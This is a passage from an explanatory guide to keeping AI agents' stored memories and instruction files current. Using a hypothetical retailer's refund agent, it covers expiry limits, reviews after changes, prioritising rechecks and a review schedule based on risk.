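| OpenSearch | Kept indefinitely unless an administrator turns on retention limits |
| Claude Code's automatic memory | Kept until the user or Claude deletes them |

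A fixed limit like Copilot's original one removes entries even if they are still right, so the agent has to learn the good ones again. A limit based on use avoids this but has the same weakness as MemArchitect's scores. It would have kept Illingworth's rule because that rule took effect in every search. Copilot's check against the code helps only with facts about a repository.

Expiry based on use also removes good entries that agents seldom need. If agents need an entry at random times, once every 60 days on average, there is a 63% chance that it will go unused for 28 days after any given use. Copilot would therefore usually delete the entry before an agent needed it again.

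Expiry works best for an entry that was meant to be temporary. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) points out that systems which store successful tool calls decide whether an entry is valid when they write it, and include nothing to indicate when it stops being valid. The retailer's strike rule, which the team leader approved on 2 March, could have had a one-week limit. The team leader would have renewed it on 9 and 16 March, while the strike continued, and could have let it lapse on 23 March, three days after the strike ended. That would have prevented the £180 refund on 26 March. The software has to store the expiry date separately from the rule's text and enforce it, because a consolidation run could drop "until 23 March" from the text as easily as it dropped "while the strike lasts".

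When a permission to issue refunds expires, the agent only has to ask again, so the retailer can let permissions expire by default. Protective rules, such as the identity check, should stay until their owners remove them.

### Reviewing after a change

A change in the work can make an entry wrong the day after a scheduled review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends making ownership specific enough to trigger a review after a change in the build system, the repository's structure, the release process or the failure that a rule guards against.

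When a code change makes an entry wrong, the best time to correct the entry is in that same change. UT Austin teaches this for lasting instructions, but has developers delete notes on unfinished work when the task is done and keep only lessons that should affect future work. Shanto and colleagues found that 65.2% of updates to CLAUDE.md files came in the same pull request as a code change and didn't follow a recent agent failure. For GitHub Copilot's instruction files, 48.2% of updates came within 14 days of an agent's pull request that had failed or needed heavy review. The timing doesn't prove why anyone made these edits, but it suggests that many teams wait for the agent to get something wrong before updating its instructions.

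A new model can make instructions unnecessary even when the code stays the same. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's built-in instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, the old instructions were to write no comments in code by default and never to write long ones. Older models wrote many incorrect comments without this rule, but it was wrong for users who wanted comments and for some complex code. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code.

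In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar say that a named owner must approve any change to Claude Code's built-in instructions, and that the team runs its full set of evaluations on each new model. Older models still get the long version of the instructions. A team that uses a cheap model for simple tasks and a strong one for hard tasks should therefore test both before deleting a rule.

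Anthropic's result applies to instructions that compensated for a model's weaknesses. A better model still can't work out that a retailer's refund limit is £50 or that a traveller now prefers business class. Wu also acknowledged that the team isn't fully confident in its tests. Changing the model is a good reason to retest rules about how the agent works, but not to discard facts and policies.

Changes in policy, tools and staff are harder to connect to entries, because the person who makes the change may not know what the agent has stored. At the retailer, a manager who signs a contract with a new courier may never have seen the rule about delivery dates. The retailer could add a question to its forms for new suppliers, new policies and departing employees, asking which of the agent's entries mention them. The owner of those entries would then search for them and check only those affected.

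Agents can report some changes themselves. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs, and Codex in only 2 of 80. The researchers' added sentence also asked for a list of inconsistencies, and with it both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. A team could collect these reports and review the entries listed in them. This works for conflicts with something the agent reads, such as code or a policy document.

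But some changes don't happen on a particular date. No single event would have prompted Illingworth to reopen the memory file. Only a calendar reminder or an expiry date would have, and Illingworth would still have had to recognise that the rule was outdated.

### Which entries to check first

A large change can put hundreds of entries in doubt at once. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, studied how an agent should choose which entries to recheck when each check uses a step it could have spent on its task. They gave a small language model 26 correct entries about a simulated world of sites, paths and settings, then changed the world without telling the model. With no rechecking, the agent succeeded in 85.8% of the relevant steps while its entries were still right and in 6.3% once they were wrong.

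The method estimates the probability q that an entry is stale. If using a stale entry costs ℓ and doing without a good one costs g, the value of checking it is:

min(qℓ, (1 − q)g)

Suppose a stale refund rule would cost the retailer £100 and suspending a good one would cost £20. If the rule has a 1% chance of being stale, a check is worth £1, because the rule is almost certainly fine. At 95%, a check is also worth £1, because the retailer should suspend the rule without checking. A check is worth most, about £17, when the chance that the rule is stale is one in six. The method also prioritises entries that the agent uses often and answers that will stay valid for a long time.

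With the same limit on checks, this method succeeded in 10.0 percentage points more of the relevant steps than one that rechecked entries without considering whether each check was worthwhile. When Wu and colleagues removed the limit, their method used 11.0% of its steps for checks. The other method used 70.7% and still did worse than theirs had done with the limit. They also tested rules that assumed entries become invalid at a steady rate, which did badly when the world changed irregularly.

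An agent in a simulation can check whether a path is open by going there, but a person reviewing a discount policy may have to find a manager and ask, and has no reliable estimate of q. The reviewer can still apply the same reasoning by suspending entries that are probably wrong, skipping those that someone has just confirmed, and spending the time on doubtful entries that could do serious harm.

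### What older rule stores show

Payment companies have long reviewed rules on fixed dates. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies that handle card data to review their firewall configurations, the rules for which network traffic to let through, at least every six months. Version 4 also requires them to review users' accounts and access rights at least every six months, and managers must confirm that the access is still appropriate. For accounts that software uses, each company sets the interval through its own risk analysis.

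PCI DSS gives no measurements to support reviewing every six months rather than every three or twelve. An auditor can easily confirm that a review took place on time, but can tell little from a signature and a date about whether the reviewer considered each rule or approved the whole list at once. Avishai Wool's surveys of corporate firewalls, published in 2004 and 2010, found that many had badly written rules and that more complex sets of rules contained more errors. These findings support keeping a store small, but the surveys didn't compare companies that reviewed at different intervals.

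Hospitals provide a closer parallel to stale entries. Many use software that alerts doctors according to stored rules. In 2016 Adam Wright and colleagues described four malfunctions in such rules at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In one, an alert to monitor thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone stopped working because someone had changed the drug's identifier in another system. In another, an accidental edit disabled an alert about lead screening for children. Of the chief medical information officers who answered the researchers' survey, 93% had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw one at least once a year.

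Wright and colleagues concluded that such malfunctions often last a long time and that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect. Doctors can complain about an alert that appears wrongly, but they may not notice one that never appears, just as Illingworth didn't notice the missing papers. A reviewer who reread the amiodarone rule every month could have approved it every time, because its text was the same before and after it failed. Running the rule on a test patient who took the drug would have exposed the fault at once.

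### One review from start to finish

When the deliveries team leader at the retailer reviews the team's rules, the first step is to list everything that can affect the agent: company and team rules, skills, shared memory and standing permissions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends asking Claude for this list and then comparing it with the program's record of the files it loaded. Some files load only when the agent needs them, so they may be missing from the record at the start of a session. For important work, the handbook also recommends recording the exact version of each file.

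The list often includes two sources on the same subject. In Dawarich, an open-source program for recording where someone has travelled, Shanto and colleagues found that AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specified different tools for checking JavaScript formatting. Of 386 pairs of matching sections from different instruction files, 16.1% would have led agents to behave differently. The reviewer has to match entries by subject, because typical AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in the same repository covered nearly the same topics but used different headings for most of them.

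Next, the team leader compares each entry with whatever currently decides the matter, such as the latest refund policy, the payment system or the manager in charge. Following the entry's source link may not be enough. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a memory that an agent wrote from a record on day 31. A new record replaced the old one on day 68, but the memory didn't change and its link still correctly pointed to the first record. At the retailer, a rule that cites January's refund policy may still match that document even though the company issued a new policy in June.

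Reading the entries doesn't show how the agent uses them, so the team leader also runs a few past cases with known answers. *The Agent Memory Audit* recommends running the cases once with memory on and once with it off, and clearing all of the memory if it makes results worse on three or more tasks. For the deliveries team, the cases could be a missing parcel, a late one and a caller who fails the identity check. The team leader runs them in a test copy that can't pay real refunds. If the agent refunds the late parcel immediately only when its memory is on, an entry is probably responsible. The team leader should repeat any surprising result before acting on it.

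The handbook distinguishes between whether a file loaded, whether it influenced the agent, whether anything enforced it and whether the outcome was right, which are easy to confuse. An agent can load the refund limit, ignore it and still pay the correct amount because the customer asked for less. The system built by Zhang and colleagues helps show whether an entry influenced the agent. After each task, it records whether each entry the agent received was violated, did not apply, shaped the work or had no visible effect. A lack of visible effect isn't a reason to delete a rule that guards against a rare mistake.

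The team leader then corrects, narrows, deletes or renews each entry. Deleting an entry may take more than a request to the agent. Microsoft says that if a user asks Copilot to forget a memory stored in the cloud, Copilot only marks the memory down, and the user has to remove it permanently in GitHub's settings. When renewing an entry, the team leader should note when to review it next, such as "check again when the courier contract ends in October". The team leader should then rerun the test cases, in case a correction has caused a new problem.

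The review record should list the faults found, because figures from the review can then replace the assumed numbers in the interval calculation. Suppose the team leader finds eight faulty entries, and a colleague who checks the same list separately finds six, four of which the team leader also found. The team leader caught four of the colleague's six, so d is about 67%. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12 faults. The two people found ten between them, so two probably remain. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and it will be too low if both people tend to miss the same kind of fault.

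### A schedule by risk

The schedule below is a reasoned proposal for the retailer. Nobody has tested it against an alternative.

| Entries | Fixed review | Expiry | Review at once when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that protect money, identity or customers' data | Monthly | None | The policy, the payment system or the owner changes |
| Permissions to act without asking | Monthly | 30 days unless the owner renews them | A connected tool changes or an employee changes jobs |
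| Other company and team rules | Every three months | None | The process or the model changes |
| Temporary rules | At each renewal | One week | The event behind the rule ends |
| Personal preferences | Every six months, starting with the most used | None | The employee corrects the agent on the same point twice |
| Notes on facts the software can look up | A sample of 60 every six months | When the task ends, or after 28 days without use | The source changes |

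Reviewing by risk also saves time. Suppose a store of 400 entries contains 20 protective rules and permissions, 80 other rules and 300 notes that the software can look up. At one minute per entry, monthly reviews of the first group would take four hours a year, quarterly reviews of the second a little over five, and sample checks of the notes two. The total of about 11 hours is less than half the 27 hours a year needed to read everything each quarter, and reviewers would check the riskiest entries three times as often. Testing, and reviews after a change, would take extra time.

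The retailer should adjust these intervals based on what its reviews find. If a monthly review finds a refund rule that has already cost money, the team leader could check those rules every two weeks for a while. If several reviews find no problems, a second person should recheck some of the entries before the team moves to a longer interval, because the first reviewer may have stopped reading carefully.
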